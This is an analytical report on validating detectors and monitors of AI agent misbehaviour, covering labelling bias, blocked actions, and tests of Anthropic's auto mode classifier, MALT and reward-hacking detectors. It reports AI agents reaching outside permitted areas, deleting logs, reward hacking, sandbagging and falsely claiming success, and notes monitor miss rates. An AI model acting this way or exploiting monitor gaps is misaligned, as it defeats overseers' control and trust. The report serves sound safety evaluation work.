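Suppose the labelling model correctly labels 160 of the 200 failures, and the detector flagged 152 of those 160. The model also labels 500 harmless sessions as failures, and the detector flagged 450 of them because both models misclassify the same kinds of command. The detector appears to catch 602 of 660 failures by these labels. Its recall appears to be 91% instead of 80%, and its precision 5.9% instead of 1.6%.

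Labelling errors that are unrelated to the detector's errors are no better for estimating recall. If the same number of labelling errors were spread at random, the detector would have flagged 128 of the 160 correctly labelled failures but only about 5 of the 500 mislabelled sessions, so its recall would appear to be 20%. In both cases the labelling model mislabels only 0.05% of the harmless sessions, but that is enough to ruin the estimate because the mislabelled sessions outnumber the real failures.

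People can remove these errors with fairly little work by reading the 660 sessions that the model labelled as failures. Reading those sessions won't reveal the failures that the model missed, so the team still needs to review others.

Labelling can also bias results in the detector's favour without a second model. Suppose reviewers read flagged sessions in full but count an unflagged session as harmless unless a customer complains. If customers complain about only 4 of the 40 missed failures, measured recall is 98%. Medical researchers call this use of different checks differential verification. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look better on both recall and false positives.

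In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of heart-disease screening in children, every child who screened positive and a random sample of those who screened negative had the same check, a full heart ultrasound. A blinded panel of seven experts judged the images. At least two members read each one, and a third settled disagreements. Reviewers of agent sessions could work the same way, without seeing the detector's score. They should also have evidence that the detector lacks, such as the state of the files after the session.

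### Controls that somebody happened to examine

Sessions that somebody has already read and found harmless have reliable labels, but they may be poor controls because the reason people read them may be connected to the signals under test.

Ueland, Basnet and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, measured the effect of such a choice in the records of a US medical centre. They studied tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder. Doctors often need a scan to diagnose a tear, so some researchers argue that controls should also have had one. About 3% of the patients with tears had type 1 diabetes, compared with 1% of controls chosen without requiring a scan and 4% of controls who had been scanned. In the paper's main comparison, diabetes looked like a risk factor for tears with the first group of controls (odds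 ratio 1.78) and protective with the second (0.75).

People have a shoulder scan because their shoulder hurts. If the scan shows no tear, the pain probably has another cause, and diabetes is linked to several other causes of shoulder pain, including frozen shoulder. Over half of the scanned controls had an earlier shoulder injury, compared with 7% of the other controls.

The scan requirement explains only part of the reversal. In the full samples, the odds ratio was just over 2 without the requirement and 0.92 with it, so the association disappeared but did not clearly reverse. The odds ratio fell to 0.75 when the analysis also excluded people without a recorded body mass index, and to 0.60 when it was further limited to people with genetic data. The share of scanned controls with diabetes rose with each added condition, from 4% to 6% and then 11%. The association between body mass index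 and tears was about the same with either kind of control, so no single correction would work for every signal.

Ueland and colleagues recommend comparing several control groups, which is good advice for predictors too. They also suggest combining scanned cases with controls who did not need a scan, which may suit research into causes but could mislead in a test of a predictor. The scanned cases had used the medical centre on 48 days on average and the unscanned controls on 11, so a predictor could separate them by counting visits. For an agent log, drawing controls at random from all sessions and having reviewers read them is safer.

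A model trained only on examined records can rank unexamined ones worse than chance. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on emergency patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). All the patients in the training data had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, and the models learned to predict who would then need a stent or bypass surgery. Among tested patients, the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who had neither this test nor a stress test, the models' scores predicted death and other serious cardiac events within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.38 to 0.48, where 0.5 is chance.

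The proposed explanation is that doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore often ill, and a model that sees only the ECG can learn to associate a normal ECG with illness. In the simulation, the ranking reversed only when testing was selective and many cases did not show on the ECG. Weighting the tested patients by their ECGs did not prevent the reversal. Weighting them by everything that had influenced the decision to test did prevent it, but researchers rarely have that information.

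The comparison also used a different outcome for untested patients, because nobody knows which of them needed a stent, and that may explain part of the drop. However, results for different diagnoses support the earlier explanation. Among untested patients, models trained on types of heart attack that usually show on an ECG still had AUROCs of about 0.7, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show, had an AUROC of 0.31.

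A monitor that reads only an agent's commands could go wrong in the same way. If reviewers review sessions with ordinary-looking commands only after a customer reports damage, those commands will be associated with failure in the reviewed sessions.

### Failures that are missing from the log

Some failures are missing because their records did not survive. The Catalog of Bias entry *Prevalence-incidence (Neyman) bias* gives the example of a pneumonia study that enrols only hospital patients and so misses everyone who died before admission. Researchers who look late can also miss mild or brief cases. The entry reports finding no formal studies of how large this bias is.

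An agent could cause the same problem by deleting the disk that holds its log. Suppose 50 sessions ended this way, in addition to the 200 failures in the example log, and the detector flagged only 10 of those 50. Its recall would be 80% on the surviving log but 68% (170 of 250) on all failures. The corrections for censoring don't help here, because they assume records end for reasons unrelated to the failure.

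To avoid missing cases of a disease, epidemiologists usually count new cases as they occur instead of looking for existing ones later. A team can do the equivalent for agents by sending each log entry to a separate machine as the agent acts. It can also compare the log with an independent list of started sessions, such as billing records, and investigate every session that is missing from the log or ends abruptly.

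In other cases the record survives but contains only a proxy for the harm. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Its cost predictions appeared well calibrated for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score, which checking the predictions against costs could not reveal.

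Complaints, refunds and restored backups are biased proxies for agent failures when some customers report a larger share of their failures than others. If one group reports 80% of failures and another 20%, a predictor trained on complaints will tend to rate the first group's sessions about four times as risky for the same true risk. Testing the predictor against complaints would make these ratings look correct, because the test data has the same bias. The team can detect the bias by having reviewers read random samples of sessions from both groups, or sessions picked by a second signal if failures are too rare for random sampling.

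### Alarms that prevent the failure

Suppose staff act on the example detector's alarms and stop some of the 160 failures in time. The log records those sessions as harmless, so the alarms look false. If s is the share of correct alarms that lead to prevention and Se is the true recall, then

measured recall = Se(1 − s) / (1 − Se·s).

The detector is the same in every row of this table:

| Correct alarms that prevent the failure | Failures left in the log | Measured recall | Measured precision |
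|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 120 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 80 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 48 | 17% | 0.1% |

A detector looks worse as staff prevent more of the harm it predicts. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes this for clinical models, which appear to degrade faster when the model and the treatment it triggers are more effective. Retraining the model on data collected after it was deployed can make the problem worse, because the patients it used to flag now appear to be at low risk. Zhang and Coston report a similar error in child welfare, where models trained on recorded outcomes rated children as low-risk when an intervention had protected them.

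The researcher therefore needs the risk that a session would have had without an intervention. Zhang and Coston write it as

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

Y(0) is the outcome without an intervention, X the recorded features, Y the recorded outcome, and T = 0 means nobody intervened. The researcher estimates the risk from sessions that nobody stopped. This is valid only if the stopped sessions would have failed as often, had they continued, as unstopped sessions with the same recorded features, and if some sessions of every kind did continue. If reviewers stop the sessions that look worst to them for reasons the log doesn't contain, the estimate will be too low.

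A team that has a language model write its validation code should state this target explicitly. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for data in which past decisions had affected the outcomes. Without guidance, none of the first six models corrected for this in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In another 57% of child-welfare responses, they mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt named the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of responses were correct.

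### Blocked actions

When a permission system blocks an agent's command, nobody learns whether the command would have done harm. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in bail decisions, where a court can see whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes the difficulty to evaluating a new system on data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

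Without further assumptions, the log may put only very wide bounds on a detector's recall. Suppose it contains 40 observed failures, of which the detector flagged 30, and 1,000 blocked actions, of which the detector flagged 700. Recall could be anywhere from 9% (30 of 340), if only the 300 unflagged blocked actions would have done harm, to 99% (730 of 740), if only the 700 flagged ones would have.

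A single figure requires assumptions about the blocked actions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains one by assuming that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded data, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Both assumptions are doubtful here. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), evaluations can mislead when the people deciding relied on information that isn't in the data. Cases that every expert would refuse also never get an outcome (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018). If the permission system always blocks commands that delete a production database, no weighting of the observed cases can show how often those commands would have done harm.

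Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose two people each review 1,000 randomly assigned requests from agents. One approves 950 and the other 800. The researcher takes the 950 approved requests, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 150 that the detector scores highest. This leaves 800, the same number that the stricter person approved. If 10 of these did harm, compared with 16 of the stricter person's 800, the detector made better use of the extra refusals. The method works even if both people relied on information that nobody recorded. But it requires random assignment and at least one lenient decision-maker, and it compares the detector with people but doesn't estimate the detector's recall.

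### What it costs to observe the outcome

The most direct remedy is silent running, in which the detector scores every session but nobody sees its alarms. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way. Outcomes then don't depend on the detector, though older monitors and watchful users may still prevent some failures. However, the team lets failures happen that it could have stopped, up to 160 in the example log. That may be acceptable when the failures waste compute, but not when they leak medical records.

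Even a silent run does not measure how much harm the detector will prevent. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that the number of correctly flagged outcomes is only an upper limit on the number alarms could prevent. The actual number depends on how people respond to the alarms.

A more limited option is to withhold a random share of the alarms. If the system withholds 10%, about 1,016 flagged sessions continue without intervention and about 16 of them fail. Each of these failures stands for ten, so about 160 of all flagged sessions would fail without intervention, a precision of 1.6%. With only 16 failures, the estimate could easily be off by a third or more. The team also allows up to 16 failures that it could have prevented. It can withhold a smaller share of the alarms about severe harm and give the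 withheld cases larger weights, but if it never withholds such alarms, it learns nothing about their precision.

The team can avoid this harm by labelling the attempt instead of the damage. If an agent issues a command to delete a customer's database, the session counts as a failure even if the permission system blocks the command. Reviewers then have to judge what the command would have done, which is harder than checking whether the database still exists. Labelling attempts works only when the intervention comes after the attempt. If a predictor stops a session at step 30, an attempt the agent would have made at step 40 never enters the log.

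Blocked attempts may also be easier to detect than those that got through, because simple permission rules stop the crudest commands. Suppose a detector flags 160 of 200 harmful actions that got through and 95 of 100 that the permission system blocked. Its recall is 85% for all attempts but only 80% for the actions that did harm, so the team should report the two groups separately.

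## How have detectors of misbehaviour in AI system logs been validated so far?

A team testing a detector on a real log must first find or produce some failures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests of a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may run a command. The test data include 52 dangerous actions that the agent attempted in employees' sessions. Snowflake, a data-platform company, reviewed 610 of its own sessions that its detector had flagged. METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks. In some of these runs, METR had prompted the agent to misbehave. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues generated chatbot conversations to build a detector of behaviour that may harm users psychologically. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*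 (2026) describes a test in which machine-learning researchers looked for staged sabotage.

| Test | Source of the failures | Who labelled them | Harmless comparison | Share of failures | When scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Real sessions, plus synthetic data leaks | Employees who denied an action, or later reviewers | 10,000 real tool calls | Unknown | Before each action |
| Snowflake | Real sessions | Reviewers | Other flagged sessions | Unknown | From recorded sessions |
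| METR | Test tasks, partly on instruction | People, helped by keyword searches | 9,243 runs, of which people reviewed 1,014 | About 15% | After the run |
| Akpinar and colleagues | Synthetic conversations | Language models, with one person checking a sample | Other responses in the same data | 2.7% of labels | After each response |
| *Auditors Struggle* | Staged sabotage | Known in advance | Transcripts without sabotage | 50% | After the run |

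The two tests on real failures give no base rate, and the base rate in the other three largely reflects how many failures the researchers chose to produce. Precision in any of the five tests is therefore a poor guide to precision on an ordinary log. None of the five is a nested case-control study, and none follows sessions forward from an index date to see which will fail. The tests do show that language models can recognise many kinds of misbehaviour in a written record, but it is still largely unknown what share of real failures the models would catch and how many false alarms they would raise.

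### One classifier, four miss rates

Different teams have tested Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent, Claude Code, on different failures, which shows how much the choice of failures matters. Claude Code normally needs the user's approval before it runs a command, and users accept 93% of these requests. In auto mode, the classifier replaces this approval step. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. A fast first stage outputs yes or no, and a second stage applies reasoning to the actions flagged by the first. The classifier scores each action just before it runs, so a test can use the same index dates as live operation.

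Besides the 52 real attempts, Anthropic tested the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds an experiment that replaced one permission request in each of 1,053 coding sessions with a clearly dangerous command. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used tasks that deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the evaluation's results.

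| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attempts from real sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Actions on ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% |

Differences in the kind of failure tested probably explain most of the variation in the classifier's scores, although the classifier may also have changed between tests. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. Synthetic leaks, such as sending passwords to an unknown server, don't test whether the classifier can judge consent, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well it works on real sessions.

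The ambiguous tasks make consent as hard as possible to judge. They came from four routine jobs, such as cleaning up old branches or restarting a service. The agent took 253 actions, and the classifier blocked 27 of the 142 that should have been blocked and 22 of the 111 that were harmless.

The 81% miss rate includes actions that the classifier never checked. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check, on the grounds that users can review such edits later. According to BestHub, only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, which missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones among them. That works out to 64 misses out of 91, so the other 51 misses were actions that never reached the classifier. The 81% is the miss rate for the whole permission system, which is what protects the user.

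Another Claude model labelled these actions, with some human checks. Any mistakes it shared with the classifier would have made the classifier look better than it was, so they are unlikely to explain the high miss rate. Neither 17% nor 81% can be taken as the miss rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often ordinary requests are that ambiguous.

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 30%. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so failures that nobody noticed are missing. There may be many of these, because people approve nearly every request. If unnoticed actions are harder for the classifier to recognise, its true miss rate is higher.

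Anthropic also used its set of real attempts to tune the first stage, and it left out the agent's explanations and tool outputs partly because including them lowered performance on that set. A classifier usually does somewhat better on the data that guided its design than on new data.

The false-positive rate on the 10,000 real tool calls was 0.4%, or 40 calls. Anthropic does not say whether anyone checked that all 10,000 were harmless. If 10 of the 40 blocked calls were in fact dangerous, the actual false-positive rate would be 0.3%. Precision also depends on how rare dangerous actions are, which the separate sets cannot measure. With 83% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate, precision would be 17% if one action in 1,000 were dangerous and 2% if one in 10,000 were.

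A false alarm does little harm in this system, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way. That matters in long sessions, which involve many checks. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions included a refusal. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals.

### Comparing the classifier with people

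The planted-command experiment also tested people on the same task. The 1,053 paid testers knew that they were in a study but not what it measured. They refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier, judging the same commands, blocked it in 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own code, so the experiment may underestimate how careful users are in practice. The experiment also measures only recall, because every planted command was dangerous.

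Anthropic examined real user sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how severe the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions, but both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, 63 of them harmful, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. The pipeline could plausibly flag auto mode more often, because those sessions tend to run longer and contain more actions. Randomly sampling all sessions from each mode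 would avoid this problem, but the comparison could still be biased if users who choose manual approval do riskier work.

Anthropic took more care over the test data in its work with Apollo Research, a safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding records. Anthropic used some successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. The same caution applies to all the tests here that use planted or synthetic failures.

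### When people read only the flagged sessions

Snowflake's detector analyses the whole sequence of an agent's actions to find users who direct it towards an attack or other unauthorised work. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, with access to the original request, evidence of authorisation and the outcome. They confirmed 21, judged 561 to be authorised work, listed 2 as candidates and left 26 open until they had more context. Precision is therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 undecided sessions are counted as confirmed.

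Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. This is strong evidence about what a detector will mistake for an attack in ordinary use, and a staged test with clearly harmless controls might not reveal it. But the detector targets only users who misuse agents, and the 21 confirmed cases also include agents that exceeded their instructions. The cases include both blocked attempts and actions that took effect.

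Snowflake says that these results don't measure production accuracy, because the detector selected the sessions. It doesn't report how many sessions were screened, so the workload is unclear. The 610 flags could be 6% of 10,000 sessions or 0.06% of a million. Recall is unknown because nobody reviewed the unflagged sessions. Snowflake cites 98.2% accuracy for faster decision models in its next phase, but this figure is hard to interpret for rare failures, because a detector that never flagged anything in the example log would be 99.98% accurate.

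Other researchers also check only the flagged cases. In *RSI-Master* (2026), a system in which agents run experiments to improve AI models, GPT-6 searches the experiment records for cheating, and human experts recheck every case it identifies. This removes false accusations but does not find the cheating that GPT-6 missed, which is the usual form of verification bias. The paper describes agreement between GPT-6 and the experts as high but gives no number.

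*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the intended work. In the most common form, the agent's answer matched the correct one but appeared in nothing the agent had read or computed. The researchers checked every verdict of this kind for two models by hand and confirmed all 63. By the rule of three, the true precision for such verdicts is probably at least 95%.

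To look for missed cheating, the researchers inserted the correct answer into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which nothing accounted for the answer, and 2 of the 45 in which executed code had produced it. The inserted answer was correct in both groups, so the detector could not have told them apart just by recognising correct answers. Its recall of 95% (interval 82% to 99%) applies only to this kind of cheating, and it could still miss an agent that cheats in a way the researchers did not think of.

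### Missing verdicts

Even when a detector reads every record, it doesn't always return a verdict. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 97 runs of Google's Gemini included 25 classed as cheating, 44 classed as clean and 28 without a verdict. The cheating rate was 36.2% if the runs without a verdict were left out, 25.8% if they were counted as clean and 54.6% if they were counted as cheating. The paper reports the full range from 25.8% to 54.6% because verdicts are unlikely to be missing at random.

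*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) gives a reason why missing verdicts may be concentrated among failures. The auditing model sometimes refused the task because its safety training led it to reject harmful content. In a version that audited only selected parts of each record, it refused 14 unsafe runs and one safe run. Dropping these 15 runs would overstate recall if the auditor had no other way of catching the 14 unsafe ones. In live use, a refused session needs either a human reviewer or a rule that counts the refusal as an alarm.

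The share of transcripts with missing scores can also differ between detectors. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested several models as judges of reward hacking on transcripts from MALT and another collection, TRACE. Two models returned scores for 936 transcripts and another for only 908. The 28 missing scores may have little effect on an overall average, but they could change recall noticeably when the data contain few failures, so a fair comparison uses the same transcripts for every detector.

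### How staged failures set the base rate

According to *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), the most widely adopted monitor is a language model that reads what the agent wrote or did. METR tested simple versions on MALT. The best had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a task). Because MALT includes 21 models and 403 tasks, the result does not depend on one agent's style. However, agents told to misbehave may do so more openly than agents that misbehave unprompted.

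OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes another study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in agent logs. Detection rates for sandbagging were between 71% and 81%, and those cases were all synthetic. The article also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. These figures are second-hand and need checking against the original study.

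If they are right, precision was 40%, and reviewers would open 2.5 flagged logs for each failure. A team can't work out the false-positive rate from that precision alone, because the rate also depends on how common reward hacking was in the data. Suppose that one log in ten contained reward hacking and that the 98% recall applies to the same data. The false-positive rate must then have been about 16%. On the example log, a detector with that rate would have a precision of 0.12%, and reviewers would open more than 800 flagged sessions for each failure. If only one log in a thousand had contained reward hacking, the false-positive rate would have been 0.15%, and the detector would be far more useful.

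The way a test scenario is set up can change the base rate of misbehaviour by a factor of ten or more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, a set of more than 1,700 scenarios that Anthropic used to calibrate the auto mode classifier. Each scenario places something useful just outside the area the agent is supposed to stay in. Recent Claude models looked or reached outside that area 21% to 32% of the time, but about 2% or less when their instructions described the area and its rules. The example detector would have a precision of 96% at a base rate of 25% and 62% at a base rate of 2%, compared with 1.6% on the example log.

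Human auditors in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* were told that half of the transcripts contained sabotage and faced no penalty for wrong guesses, both of which encouraged them to report anything suspicious. A reviewer of ordinary logs who has just read 50 harmless sessions would probably be less alert, like the testers who stopped refusing dangerous commands.

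These auditors struggled even with an AI-written audit report, a coding assistant and about 90 minutes per transcript. People who label transcripts in other tests may therefore also miss subtle sabotage, especially if they have only a few minutes for each. Spending 90 minutes on each of the 10,158 sessions that the example detector flags would take over 15,000 hours.

Recall also depends on the mix of failures. *hacktrace* (2026) tested detectors of shortcuts in code, such as hard-coding the expected answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one detector caught 92% of all shortcuts but only 71% of those in tasks where the agent could edit the tests. A team whose agents can edit their tests would therefore overestimate recall if it relied on the overall figure. In *Efficient Auditing*, one rule for raising alarms added eight correct detections and one false alarm on the test data, but two correct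 detections and five false alarms on the validation data. Its precision was 89% or 29%, depending on which tasks the researchers happened to put in each set, though both figures rest on fewer than ten alarms.

To check the hacktrace labels, an annotator who was not an author read 305 records without seeing the labelling model's verdicts. The records came from every category of shortcut, so the rates of agreement describe the categories and not the whole collection. A simple rule had labelled only 30 of the 305 harmless. Even if all 30 labels were right, the rule of three implies that up to 10% of such labels could still be wrong. The audit is therefore much better at finding records wrongly labelled as shortcuts than at finding missed shortcuts.

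### A detector of risk factors for psychological harm

A harmful action by a coding agent usually leaves a trace in the log, but psychological harm may not, because it can build up over weeks and depends on the user. Akpinar and colleagues therefore detect eight kinds of chatbot response that might contribute to psychological harm, such as those in which the chatbot claims to be conscious or presents itself as a substitute for human relationships.

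The test set contained 1,000 generated conversations or prompts for each behaviour. Running them on three main target models produced 47,062 usable responses. A language model judged each response three times for each behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. Of these labels, 2.7% were positive. The prompts were designed to provoke the behaviours, so this rate does not estimate how common the behaviours are in real conversations.

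One person then labelled a sample of 644 responses, chosen to include enough positive examples, and agreed with the model on 92.4% of the labels. The researchers used 70% of these responses to set thresholds and the other 30% for the final test. Their best detector uses a simple classifier to select likely positives and a language model to confirm them. It averaged 86% precision and 76% recall over the eight behaviours.

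The test sample had a much higher share of likely positives than ordinary conversations do. The first stage forwarded 27% of cases in the test but only 2.9% in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with earlier ChatGPT models. The 86% figure therefore applies only to the test sample. On two other collections, people checked flagged responses and estimated the detector's precision at 97% and 76%. Nobody labelled a representative sample of the unflagged responses, so the detector's recall has not been measured outside the synthetic data.

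One of the WildChat figures also looks wrong. The paper reports that the combined detector flagged 1.5% of responses and the language model alone flagged 0.4%, but the combined detector flags a response only if the language model also flags it. Variation between repeated runs of the model is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The tests also exposed a type of harmless response that the training data lacked. Akpinar and colleagues had excluded prompts that asked for role-play, but users of Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, role-play a lot. In those conversations, the language model flagged 27% of responses for claiming a physical body. About 77% of the flagged responses contained stage directions between asterisks, compared with 25% of the others. The model may have wrongly flagged fiction as literal claims, or it may have found real claims that the trained classifiers missed.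 More human labels would be needed to tell which. The synthetic test could not have revealed the problem because it contained almost no role-play.

In a collection of conversations linked to delusions, once the detector had flagged a behaviour, it was about 4 to 7 times as likely as usual to flag the same behaviour in the next response. The 6,237 responses came from only 705 conversations, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated responses would. Akpinar and colleagues regard the clusters of flags as a possible signal of trouble, since repeated claims may matter more than a single one.

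The study by Akpinar and colleagues has no data on what happened to the users, so it validates a detector of chatbot behaviour, not a predictor of harm. They acknowledge this and call for separate longitudinal validation that links the behaviour to independently assessed outcomes. Until that is done, a high count of flagged responses is not evidence that a user is in danger.

### Telling cheating from honest failure

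A monitor can appear to detect reward hacking when it only recognises bad work. Agents that cheat often leave the real task unfinished, but so do many agents that try honestly and fail. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests for this by comparing attempts to exploit a task with honest failures. To make the two groups more alike, it limits the honest failures in its AUROC to those with a positive "gap", a measure unrelated to the gap before a prediction horizon. Of these validations, this one comes closest to a matched design.

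The monitors did not receive the labels or the verdict of the program that checked the work. In one version they received the complete log of actions and results recorded by the host computer, so they did not have to rely on the agent's own description. The paper tested three language models as monitors and found that more capable models were better at telling cheating from failure. It measured capability by how often each model could do the task itself. The best model succeeded 9 times in 10, and the weakest never did.

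Its main criteria for success were an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a false-positive rate of at most 20% among honest failures. Because the comparison is matched, the AUROC measures whether the monitor does more than recognise bad work, so it is not comparable with the 0.96 on MALT. A false-positive rate of 20% would be far too high for most logs. If 100,000 sessions in the example log were honest failures, it would allow 20,000 false alarms among them alone, and precision would be below 1% even with perfect recall. Parts of the sample were also small. One criterion required the monitor to catch three out of five attempts, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 15% to 95%.

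The paper reports separate false-alarm rates for all honest failures, the restricted group and honest successes. These are more useful than a single rate because a team can weight them to match the mix of cases in its own log.

In MALT, the problem with the harmless comparison runs is different, because some of them probably contain misbehaviour. METR's staff reviewed 1,014 of the harmless runs, but presumed that 8,229 others were harmless because they had found no misbehaviour in them. Based on the reviewed runs, METR expects about 6% of the presumed harmless runs, or nearly 500, to be mislabelled. If a researcher used the presumed harmless runs as controls, a perfect detector would flag those 500 and appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. METR reports its monitors' performance at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is lower than a perfect detector could achieve on these controls.

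### Failures that a finished record does not show

All these detectors except Anthropic's mostly read material that the agent or chatbot has already produced. hacktrace is meant to work while a model is writing code, but its highest recall (98% at a false-positive rate of 1%) comes from an offline version. Reading a finished record is fine for an audit, but the steps after a failure, such as an agent's apology or a user's complaint, can make the failure much easier to recognise. None of these results shows how many steps before the harm a detector would give a warning.

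A judge that reads one record at a time will miss misconduct spread over several, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. A user might split an attack across ten sessions, each of which a careful reviewer would label harmless. If the reviewers also read one session at a time, a validation will count the missed sessions as correct rejections and overstate the judge's recall.

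A detector may also face misbehaviour that its designers did not expect. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a security exercise with no permitted solution. Such tests will help if these behaviours recur, but they give little information about the next unexpected kind of failure.

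Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour in real logs from the way users respond. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only if the user notices and reacts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined real coding sessions for agents that gave a false impression of success. Such cases were rare, but coding agents now write so much production code that even a low rate per session means many incidents. The researchers used a different, non-random dataset for each model, and warn against comparing the models.

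Both methods assume that the records are complete. *How good are slop-vestigators* tests AI investigators by giving them the records of a real incident and scoring their findings against the human report. A commenter objects that much of the original investigation consisted of noticing missing data, asking for more, and dealing with forged or absent logs. An AI investigator given a fixed set of records never has to do this, so its score may overstate how well it would handle a new incident.

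## How would a sound validation on AI agent logs be built and checked?

In some ways, agent logs are better suited than patient records to a test that follows every listed case forward, mainly because a team can restart a session from a logged step. If a reviewer stopped a session at step 30, the team can continue a copy in a sandbox (an isolated computer where the agent can do no damage) and see whether a failure follows. A hospital can't do this with a patient it has already treated. Running 50 copies also shows whether a recorded failure was almost certain or just bad luck.

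The copy may not meet the same conditions, however, because files, websites and the user's replies can differ. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reran logged ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. Some kinds of misbehaviour appeared at quite different rates than in real use, even when they used the model that had been live at the time. A team should therefore first rerun ordinary sessions with the unchanged model and check that the results match the log.

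Agents also change much faster than patients. In the traffic Williams and colleagues studied, the rate of hateful content per 100,000 responses was 11 for GPT-5, 38 for GPT-5.1, 18 for GPT-5.2 and 39 for GPT-5.4, all within about eight months. If the failure rate in the example log rose by the same factor as between the first two versions, the example detector's precision would rise from 1.6% to about 5% without any change to the detector. A validation can therefore be out of date within weeks. However, two versions often run side by side, so a team can compare them on the same days and similar tasks.

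Copies of one model share weaknesses, and sometimes instructions and messages, so 100 failures are weaker evidence than 100 unrelated illnesses would be. This overlap also makes failures easier to find, because once reviewers understand one, they can search the log for others with the same cause.

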